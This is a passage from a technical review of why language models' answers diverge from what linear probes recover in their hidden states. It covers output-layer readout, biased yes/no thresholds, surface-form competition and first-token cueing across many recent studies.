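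Small changes to the prompt show that $W$ can produce the correct answer. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten words as 14 when they were separated by spaces, but as 10 when they were separated by commas. In Ait Hou and colleagues' main test, Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted all 20 lists of ten common words, but only one of the 20 lists of eleven. When they had it write out the items before giving the number, its accuracy rose to at least 98%. Each model's $W$ was the same for every prompt, so the difference must come from the hidden states.

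The fit of the linear probes doesn't predict which models succeed, either. At the final layer, R² was 0.86 and 0.84 in the two Qwen models that counted the repeated words correctly, but 0.93 in Llama-3.2-3B, which failed.

Digit rows are also similar to one another, so a modest late change can swap two answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rows for "1" and "2" have a cosine similarity of 0.865. If the two rows are equally long, the difference between them is about half as long as either row. Much of each row therefore helps to favour digits in general rather than one digit over the other.

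Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late feed-forward block. This corrected about 20% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words, 25% of Qwen2.5-14B's and 5.5% of Gemma-2-27B's. However, in a wider test on Qwen2.5-32B, it corrected 84 wrong answers and made 182 correct ones wrong.

### The right value in the final state

A task that doesn't involve counting avoids several of these problems. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (*Attention Deficits in Language Models*, 2026) studied what they call procedural hallucinations, in which a model fails to report a value that its prompt contains. A prompt might set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and then ask for KEY1. In another task, the prompt gave one key three values in turn and asked for the first.

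Every possible answer was a single token from a list of about 50, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Karim and colleagues trained probes on the final hidden state at the position just before the answer, and measured the probes' accuracy on trials where Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong word from the list.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model ranks the right word above the other candidates | Probe, when the model chose a wrong candidate |
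|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 25.5% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First of three values | 256 | 7.4% | 35.4% |
| First of three values | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The probe can be compared directly with $W$ because both give each candidate a row of weights and choose the one with the highest score. In the first task with 256 filler tokens, the probe could often recover a value that $W$ ranked below another candidate. Unlike the counts, these values weren't readable early in the network. The same kind of probe scored 1.9% on the input vectors and 8.3% at a middle layer. With more filler or a harder question, a linear probe could recover much less of the answer, even at the end of the network.

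The probe's success is consistent with the row for "apple" responding to the stored answer and the row for "banana" responding more strongly. The filler contained "banana" 12 times, which probably raised its logit. A probe trained on these prompts can learn to discount a word that the filler repeats, but $W$ has to work for all kinds of text, including text in which a repeated word is likely to come next.

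To find where the competition arose, Karim and colleagues copied internal vectors from runs with less misleading filler into runs with more. Copying late attention outputs tended to restore the correct answer's margin, while copying the outputs of the last feed-forward blocks tended to reduce it. In another test, they repeated the correct value every 128 tokens in the filler. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the two-key task from 0 out of 400 to 399 out of 400 without changing $W$.

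### Why retraining W and changing attention both work

The margin depends on both the hidden state and the rows, so changing either can correct it. In the toy model, the rows (1, 0.5) for "Charles" and (0.5, 1) for "Alfred" gave "Charles" the same lead at the hidden states (3, 2) and (2, 1). Suppose the first state now represents a book by Darwin and the second a book by Wallace.

Changing the row for "Charles" to (−1, 3.5) fixes both answers. "Charles" now leads by 0.5 for Darwin's book, and "Alfred" leads by 0.5 for Wallace's. But in another context, where the state is (2, 0), "Charles" used to lead by 1 and now trails by 3.

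Alternatively, the earlier layers could produce (1, 2) for Wallace's book instead of (2, 1). The original rows would then correctly favour "Alfred". Either repair works on these two books, so a successful repair doesn't show which part of the model was at fault.

The repairs differ more once the model can write any token. Karim and colleagues separate errors in which the top token isn't a possible answer from errors in which the model chooses the wrong answer among the possible ones. Only the second kind could occur when Garcia allowed only digits. When any token is allowed, spaces, line breaks and punctuation also compete, and the digit rows are shorter than average. Tripling the length of all nine digit rows raised accuracy in this setting from 0% to 26.5%, close to the 26.8% with only digits allowed. This helped digits beat other tokens but couldn't change how the digits ranked against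 each other, because it tripled all their logits.

The 0% accuracy in free generation after the row repair still needs explaining. In a separate test, the unchanged model never began its answer with a digit, but it wrote one within eight tokens in 99.7% of cases and got 25.5% of answers right. With the retrained rows, it never wrote a digit within eight tokens. Garcia had fitted those rows to choose a digit immediately after the prompt, and they evidently worked badly with the later hidden states from which the model normally writes its number. When generation could use only digits, accuracy rose to 59.2%.

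The change to attention affects the hidden states at every position, so it can help the model both begin an answer and choose the right number. But its effect doesn't show that attention is the source of the error, because in one training run on counting objects, changing only the feed-forward blocks gave 96.0% accuracy in free generation, compared with 63.5% for the attention change.

The 60.7% from the row repair is also not a hard limit on what digit rows can read. With only digits allowed, nine retrained rows are nearly the same kind of classifier as the one that reached 100% on final-layer states. On an earlier set of test prompts, the row repair reached 93.8%. Garcia found no improvement from retraining 59 rows instead of nine, but that test compared only the nine digits' scores, so the extra rows could hardly have helped.

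### Where new rows made no difference

Retraining the output rows lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 70.2% to 55.6%. Probes for the answer had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with the existing rows for A, B, C and D, far above the values for counting, so those rows already used the relevant directions.

The model did poorly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for a different reason. Garcia selected problems with single-digit answers and probed the hidden state before the model had worked anything out. The probes' R² was close to zero, so the state held almost no answer for the output layer to miss. Retraining the digit rows raised accuracy only from 9.6% to 12.8%. Results on DROP, which asks questions about short passages, fell in between. Probes had an R² of about 0.21, and retraining the digit rows raised accuracy on single-digit answers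 from 20.0% to 28.0%.

MMLU is the closest of these tests to ordinary factual questions, and its results show no sign that the output layer hides the answer, but the model only has to choose among four very common letters. None of these experiments tested whether the rows for names such as "Charles" and "Alfred" respond as well to stored information about a book's author.

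## When do the logits rank answers correctly while the stated answer is wrong?

Most of the counting experiments compared a probe with the model's chosen answer. That comparison leaves out the logits, which can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the chosen answers don't. The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, where the answer depends on a single margin, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. The model answers "yes" when the margin is positive and "no" when it is negative.

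### A perfect ranking with half the answers wrong

Suppose a model judges six statements and produces these invented margins.

| Statement | True? | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 3.7 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* | Yes | 5.2 | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| Darwin wrote *The Descent of Man* | Yes | 4.8 | Yes | 1.1 | Yes |
| Wallace wrote *The Malay Archipelago* | Yes | 4.1 | Yes | 0.4 | Yes |
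| Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species* | No | 3.3 | Yes | −0.4 | No |
| Darwin wrote *The Malay Archipelago* | No | 2.9 | Yes | −0.8 | No |
| Wallace wrote *The Descent of Man* | No | 2.4 | Yes | −1.3 | No |

Every true statement has a higher margin than every false one, but the model answers "yes" to all six because no margin is below zero. Raising the logit of "no" by 3.7 would make all six answers correct.

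Researchers measure the quality of such a ranking with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC is 1 for the margins in the table, 0.5 for random scores, and below 0.5 when false items tend to score higher than true ones. Moving the threshold changes the answers but not the AUC.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, makes the same distinction. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the scores of true and false items, and the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimates. If H is the share of true items that get a "yes" and F the share of false items that do,

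$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. When a model answers "yes" to everything, H and F are both 1 and $z(1)$ is infinite. Its answers then reveal nothing about how well its margins rank the items, so one has to look at the logits.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares a probe's AUC with the margin's to find out why a model's answers are no better than chance. If the margin's AUC is high, the threshold is misplaced and can be corrected with a single number. If the probe's AUC is high but the margin's is near 0.5, $W$ reads the wrong direction, and moving the threshold won't help. If both are low, the verdict is probably absent, or at least not readable by a linear probe.

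### A model that answered "yes" 1,200 times

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually a negation. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

The arguments came from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. A probe trained on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one reached an AUC of 0.964. The model's own margin, which needs no training, reached 0.887. But every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, compared with 3.8 in the invented example.

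Subtracting one number, about 2.93, from the margins raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. This number also came from 29 structures and was tested on the remaining one. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

The probe was still more accurate, at 89.8%. $W$ may not have carried over all of the verdict, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $W$, because the probe read layer 18 at the answer token instead of the final hidden state just before the answer.

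In larger models from the same family, the threshold was no longer a problem.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy, only "yes" or "no" allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The 8B model did worse in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". The probe's lead over the margin had shrunk to about 0.01, but a probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged.

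Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect on the small model as the fitted threshold. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, and the margins before and after had a rank correlation of 0.79. The examples therefore acted mostly like a change of threshold, though they also reordered some items. Letting the model reason in writing before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could reach.

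Villuri and colleagues tested how general this was by varying the wording, answer labels and order of options for five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as "yes" and "no", accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model whose margins are all on one side of zero always gives the same answer. More informatively, the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, so changing the prompt mainly moved the threshold.

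Arbitrary labels caused a different error. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" that it didn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, so changing the threshold can't fix the error.

The lean towards "yes" was there before the training that turns a model into an assistant. The 0.6B base model, which had not had that training, already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The direction of the lean varies between models. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias towards "no" in every model it tested, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases in both directions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas with ten frontier models and found that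 such biases were widespread but differed in kind from model to model.

### The same test in a maze

A conclusion can look wrong even without its premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817, which means much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

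In a second task, designed to rule out this shortcut, an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model must judge whether it ends at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal the correct answer. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "yes" every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58. Chance is 0.5, so there was almost no information about the correct answer to recover.

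On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The margin beat chance by less than half as much as the probe did, so a new threshold would have helped little. The logic results therefore don't show that a misplaced threshold is the main problem in every task, even for the same model.

### Errors that a threshold cannot fix

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured both kinds of error in five models that take recorded speech as input. The models heard a sentence and chose among four emotions, labelled A to D. Each accuracy in the comparison concerns the same moment, when the model is about to write the letter:

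$$A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{gen}} = (A_{\text{opt}} - A_{\text{gen}}) + (A_{\text{aff}} - A_{\text{opt}}) + (A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{aff}})$$

$A_{\text{gen}}$ is the accuracy of the generated answer, and $A_{\text{opt}}$ is the accuracy of choosing the option with the highest of the four option logits. $A_{\text{aff}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on only the differences between these four logits, and $A_{\text{state}}$ is the accuracy of one trained on the whole final hidden state. The difference $A_{\text{aff}} - A_{\text{opt}}$ measures how much accuracy would improve by using the logits better. This includes gains from reweighting the logits as well as from correcting a misplaced threshold.

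The table gives the results on CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech. $A_{\text{opt}}$ is missing because it equalled $A_{\text{gen}}$ in all five models.

| Model | Generated answer | Classifier on option logits | Classifier on hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 39.9% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
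| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Across these models and a second collection, the hidden-state classifier beat the generated answers by 27.8 percentage points on average. Better use of the option logits accounts for about 10 of those points. The other 18 require information that the differences between the four logits don't contain.

Peng and Nuchged also estimated each model's overall bias toward each letter and corrected for it, without using the right answers. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 13.9 points in all ten combinations of model and collection.

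The hidden-state classifier has thousands of inputs and the logit classifier only three, so part of the 18 points may come from the larger input. The extra information also had little influence on what the models wrote. Peng and Nuchged took pairs of recordings in which one speaker said the same sentence with different emotions, and swapped parts of the recordings' hidden states at an intermediate layer. Swapping the part that the four letters' rows can read changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 points more often than a random swap of the same size. Outside that part, swapping the directions that best predicted emotion added at most 2.1 points, so later layers rarely used the emotion information there to choose a letter.

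Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, made a similar comparison on logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". On 1,000 problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, Qwen3.5-9B scored "unknown" highest 999 times and was right 33.3% of the time. They added one constant to the scores for "true" and another to those for "false", chosen so that the model would give each of the three answers equally often on a separate set of problems. Accuracy rose to 60.2%, as 371 wrong answers became right and 102 right answers became wrong. They fitted the constants without using the correct answers, and the correction still worked when they used only 25 problems for the fitting.

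But these scores covered the whole answer string, including a closing tag after the label. Choosing whichever of the three labels had the highest logit was already correct 57.4% of the time, so the constants may mostly have corrected an error that the closing tag introduced. A probe on the same hidden state reached 83.0%. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to misalignment between $W$ and the direction of the answer, but they didn't fit constants to the label logits, which would have shown how much of the difference was a threshold error.

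A backward ranking is clearer evidence of a wrong direction. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their assistant versions whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well, but the models' answers often ranked the human texts as more AI-like. Laubrock points out that a misplaced threshold can't cause this, because it shifts every item equally. The assistant versions did worse than the base models, with d′ lower by 0.34 on average.

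Assistant training helped on another task, judging whether negated statements were true. Probes were almost perfect in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect the truth, while the assistant versions' answers did. In a third experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. Its judgements of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its ranking of chat messages reversed. The direction a model uses to answer therefore depends on its training examples and may suit one kind of text but not another.

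### Gaps measured without the margin

Other studies compared a probe only with the answers a model chose. A better threshold might remove part of each gap they report, but how much is unknown.

The problem is clearest in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which compares a probe's AUC of 98.2% with the 45.1% of dangerous medical cases that Qwen2.5-7B flagged in its replies. It treats the 53-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But a model could rank the cases as well as the probe and still flag only 45.1% of the dangerous ones if its threshold for flagging were too strict.

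In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked nine models 80 yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across the models, a probe recovered the answer implied by the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the hidden states encode the answer but the yes-or-no format fails to express it.

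They checked that "yes" and "no" were correct about equally often, but this doesn't rule out a misplaced threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered "yes" to every question, so their answers don't show how well, if at all, their margins ranked the questions.

In other models, a misplaced threshold does not seem enough to explain the wrong answers. The published rates imply that Qwen2.5-7B answered "yes" to about 71% of the questions where "yes" was correct and 69% of those where it was wrong, a d′ of 0.06. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, d′ is about −0.7, which suggests that its ranking is backward, although 80 questions are too few for precise estimates. However, when Ding and Zhang calibrated Qwen2.5-7B's answers in a related test, its log-odds separated the calibration questions perfectly at a threshold of about −6.15 instead of zero. They regard this result as an artefact, but a misplaced threshold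 would also produce it.

The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its labels partly coincided with the form of the question. On new questions they built to separate causation from correlation, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The table shows each model's accuracy and how many percentage points higher the first probe scored. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age.

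| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe's gain | Llama-3.1-8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

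The probes hardly beat the models on benchmarks that mainly test knowledge. The large gaps are on questions that have a popular or stereotyped wrong answer.

In late layers, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. As with the counting probes, random directions would be too, so the angle alone is weak evidence. Across eight benchmarks, however, the angle increased with the gap, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen, though the Qwen correlation was not statistically significant.

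Park and colleagues then edited the hidden states to bring the two probes into agreement. If the columns of $P$ hold the weights of the probe for the model's choice, and $s_{\text{choice}}$ and $s_{\text{correct}}$ are the two probes' scores for the options, the smallest edit that makes the scores equal is

$$h' = h + P(P^\top P)^{-1}(s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{choice}})$$

In practice they also multiplied the target scores by 10 or 30 to strengthen the effect. Edits at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5% and Qwen's from 58.8% to 64.1%. These gains show that changing intermediate states can correct many answers, but they don't show that $W$ decoded the final state incorrectly.

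Bias toward certain positions or letters probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because Park and colleagues presented the options in several orders and chose the prompt format with the most balanced predictions. Bias toward certain kinds of answer could still matter. On the BBQ questions, "undetermined" was correct about half the time, but Llama chose it in 13% to 27% of cases, compared with 38% to 51% for the probes. A constant bias against that answer would produce this pattern even if its logit were higher on the questions where it was correct. Refitting the option logits would have tested this.

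### When nobody has listed the answers

All these tasks limit the model to a few recurring answers, which makes it possible to estimate how far off the threshold is. A question like who wrote *The Origin of Species* does not limit the answers this way. "Charles" competes with every other token in the vocabulary, and it is the right first token for only a tiny share of questions. Raising its logit on every question would correct some answers but make many others wrong.

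Recognising a right answer is also different from producing it. A model could rank all six invented statements correctly and still fail to name Darwin when asked for the author.

The edit that Park and colleagues learned from multiple-choice questions carried over only weakly to open-ended ones. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA without answer options from 41.7% to 44.2%, but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 91.6% to 90.7%.

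Open answers also make probes harder to interpret. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the hidden states. For the 4B model, the features reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Many wrong answers were fragments, so a reader could spot the error. Before the model began to write, features of the problem, such as the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe. The right conclusion may still have been in the hidden states, but these probes gave no evidence of it.

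## Why are so many answers lost at their first token?

When a model has to name an author instead of judging a claim, the first token of its answer largely determines which author it names. The hidden state after "A:" has to favour one answer over all the others before any of the answer is in the text. Once the model has written "Charles" or "Alfred", the later tokens mostly complete the name.

Entropy measures how open such a choice is:

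$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. With the toy model's probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, the first token's entropy is 0.95 nats. If "Darwin" then has probability 0.9 and one other name has probability 0.1, the second token's entropy is 0.33 nats.

Real models show the same drop. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1 8B answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, entropy was highest at the first answer token. First-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. Across the 16 models tested, first-token entropy predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.83.

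Errors in longer texts also show up most clearly where they begin. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) used responses from four Llama-2 and Mistral models in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated passage from ordinary tokens with an AUC of nearly 0.8, but the AUC for later tokens was barely above 0.5. However, Snel and Oh did not compare the first hallucinated tokens with the first tokens of correct names, which may also have high entropy, so part of the result may reflect a difficult choice rather than an error.

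First tokens also take more layers to compute. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which the token a model eventually writes reaches the top ranks. For three-token facts that Pythia-6.9B got right, this was around layer 27 of 32 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. Single-token answers reached the top ranks around layer 15.

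These averages come from different sets of facts, with 409 prompts for the first token and 924 for the third. Gupta and colleagues found that in wrong answers, later tokens still tended to emerge sooner than the first, but multi-token answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones.

### How a more probable answer can lose

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, so it can miss the most probable answer when that answer can begin in several ways. Suppose the right answer can begin with "Charles" (probability 0.22), "Darwin" (0.18) or "C", as in "C. R. Darwin" (0.12), while the wrong answer begins only with "Alfred" (0.30). Greedy decoding picks "Alfred", which leads "Charles" by log(0.30/0.22), or 0.31. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's first tokens would instead give the right answer a total of 0.52 and a lead of log(0.52/0.30), or 0.55.

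*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea for multiple-choice questions. In one example, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave too little for "whirlpool bath" to beat "puddle". Holtzman and colleagues thought open questions were less vulnerable, because the output is likely to be right as long as correct answers hold most of the probability. This is true of sampling but not of greedy decoding, as the Darwin example shows.

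Their remedy divides the probability of each option $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a short generic prompt:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid \text{generic prompt})}$$

This division raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it helps any option that is rare in general, whether or not it has synonyms, so the gain doesn't measure how much the competition lowered accuracy.

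Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to bound the harm. If the listed options have a total probability of M, other wordings of them can hold at most 1 − M. Competition therefore can't have changed the choice when

$$1 - M < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

With 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", only 0.10 remains, too little to close the lead of 0.20. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' choices. But those prompts showed the model which wording to use, and an open question doesn't.

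### How often does this happen with open questions?

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries. For each question, they added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin a listed form of the right answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2.

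| Model (assistant version) | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Commitment failures with a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

Both percentages are shares of all wrong answers. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often go wrong on things they know, but the rates of 16% to 47% probably overstate how often this happens. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with a token that fits the right answer and then continued differently, such as writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" includes both names, so it doesn't show how probable "Adam Smith" was.

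Some of the supposed errors may also have been right answers in an unlisted form, because Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained none of the listed forms. By this rule, Llama-3.1-70B was right 44.7% of the time. Sok and colleagues, who had a language model grade the answers, found the same model right on 90.9% of TriviaQA questions and 54.0% of NQ-Open questions. Both figures are above 44.7%, so no mixture of the two sets would produce it, and the prompts or the grading must explain much of the difference. Strict grading could also exaggerate the rise with model size, because larger models give more right answers that it can reject.

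The cases in which the first token was wrong are the clearest test of surface-form competition. In one, which resembles the Darwin example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint", "St" and "C" probabilities of 0.244, 0.115 and 0.131, but it began with "Mos", which had 0.312.

Such cases were rare in large assistants. When Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of equivalent openings before choosing, this corrected only 2.4% of Llama-3.1-70B's wrong first tokens and 1.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's, or about four of 1,659 errors and two of 1,908. In the base versions of these models, it corrected 5.7% and 6.7% of wrong first tokens.

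In the typical case for Llama-3.1-70B, a single opening held 99% of the right answer's probability, and the wrong token had 1.45 times as much probability as all the right openings combined, so regrouping could not have helped. This ratio was typically 1.13 even in the smallest assistants, but it is 0.58 in the Darwin example, where the right openings combined have more probability than the wrong token.

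One of the paper's main comparisons covers answers for which Qwen3.5-9B gave the right openings a probability of at least 0.2. The most probable right opening averaged 0.26 when the first token was wrong and 0.78 when the answer was correct. The totals over all right openings, given in the appendix, differed almost as much, at about 0.26 and 0.79. The right answer therefore had less probability in the failed cases, although Yeom and colleagues at first attribute the difference to probability spread over several forms.

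In the assistants, the probability of the wrong first token rose with model size, from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but it stayed near 0.3 in the base versions. So when a large assistant gets the first token wrong, it has usually given another answer a clearly higher probability than the correct one.

### Supplying one correct token

In First-Token Cueing, Sok and colleagues placed the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's reply and let greedy decoding continue. They compared the result with the answer the model gave without help.

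They tested 16 assistant models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, another set of search queries. The cue reveals the whole answer when the right answer is a single token, so their main results use only answers of at least two tokens. Six of the models are shown here.

| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
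| Gemma-3 270M | 10,875 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3,856 | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5,936 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,628 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 3,058 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,006 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of errors, and more than 40% in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but one token corrected nearly the same share of them. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token corrected more errors than all longer openings combined.

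The grader seems reliable enough for an effect of this size. An author checked 200 of its verdicts and agreed with 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the grader had rejected an acceptable answer. Most of those answers were cued, so the errors didn't favour replies that began with the right token.

Any token placed at the start might change the reply, so Sok and colleagues also tested starts other than the right token. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average. A generic opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by less than one point. They also tried a plausible but wrong token, the most probable one in the model's distribution other than the right one. On the TriviaQA questions where such a token was available, starting with it lowered Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.3% to 51.7%, while starting with the right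 token raised it to 86.1%.

The controls show that the cue must be the correct token, but not that the model had the answer before the cue. A correct token would help and a wrong one would hurt even if the cue worked purely as a hint.

### Was the right start among the model's candidates?

If the model had nearly chosen the right first token, the cue would only be deciding between tokens of similar probability. To measure how often this happened, Sok and colleagues took the most probable first tokens that together held 95% of the probability and checked whether any of them could begin the listed answer. They also decoded greedily from each of these tokens and counted how often at least one completion was right.

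| Model | Right start among the candidates? | Errors | Corrected by the cue | Some candidate led to a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Yes | 2,004 | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | No | 2,624 | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Yes | 1,265 | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | No | 1,793 | 44.6% | 22.6% |

In about two-fifths of the errors, the model had the right start among its candidates but chose another. In the rest, the cue supplied a token that the model had almost ruled out, and it still corrected more than 40% of them. (A candidate can lead to a right answer even in the "no" rows, because the answer may have another acceptable form.)

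The right token's exact rank matters too. Averaged over the 16 models, the cue corrected 65.5% of errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, but only 30.3% when it had ranked below 1,000. The right token ranked below fifth in 71% of errors, so near misses were a minority.

### Does the cue give the answer away?

A person who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris if told that it begins with "P". An answer's first token can be an even stronger hint, because it often contains several letters or a whole word.

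The chain rule shows how strong the hint can be. If only the opening "Charles" leads to the answer "Charles Darwin", then

$$P(\text{Charles Darwin} \mid q, \text{Charles}) = \frac{P(\text{Charles Darwin} \mid q)}{P(\text{Charles} \mid q)}$$

Suppose the model gives "Alfred" a probability of 0.9 and "Charles" only 0.001, of which 0.0009 belongs to "Charles Darwin". Given "Charles" as a cue, the model completes the name with "Darwin" with a probability of 0.9, even though without the cue it gave "Charles Darwin" a thousandth of the probability of "Alfred". A correct completion therefore shows only that the model considered Darwin the most likely answer among those beginning with "Charles".

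One of several replies from Sok and colleagues is that the cue helped even when the model had just one candidate, so the cue wasn't merely choosing among candidates. In those cases, it beat the model's own candidate by 5.3 points in Llama-3.1 8B and 1.9 points in the 70B model. But this comparison includes single-token answers, which the cue supplies in full.

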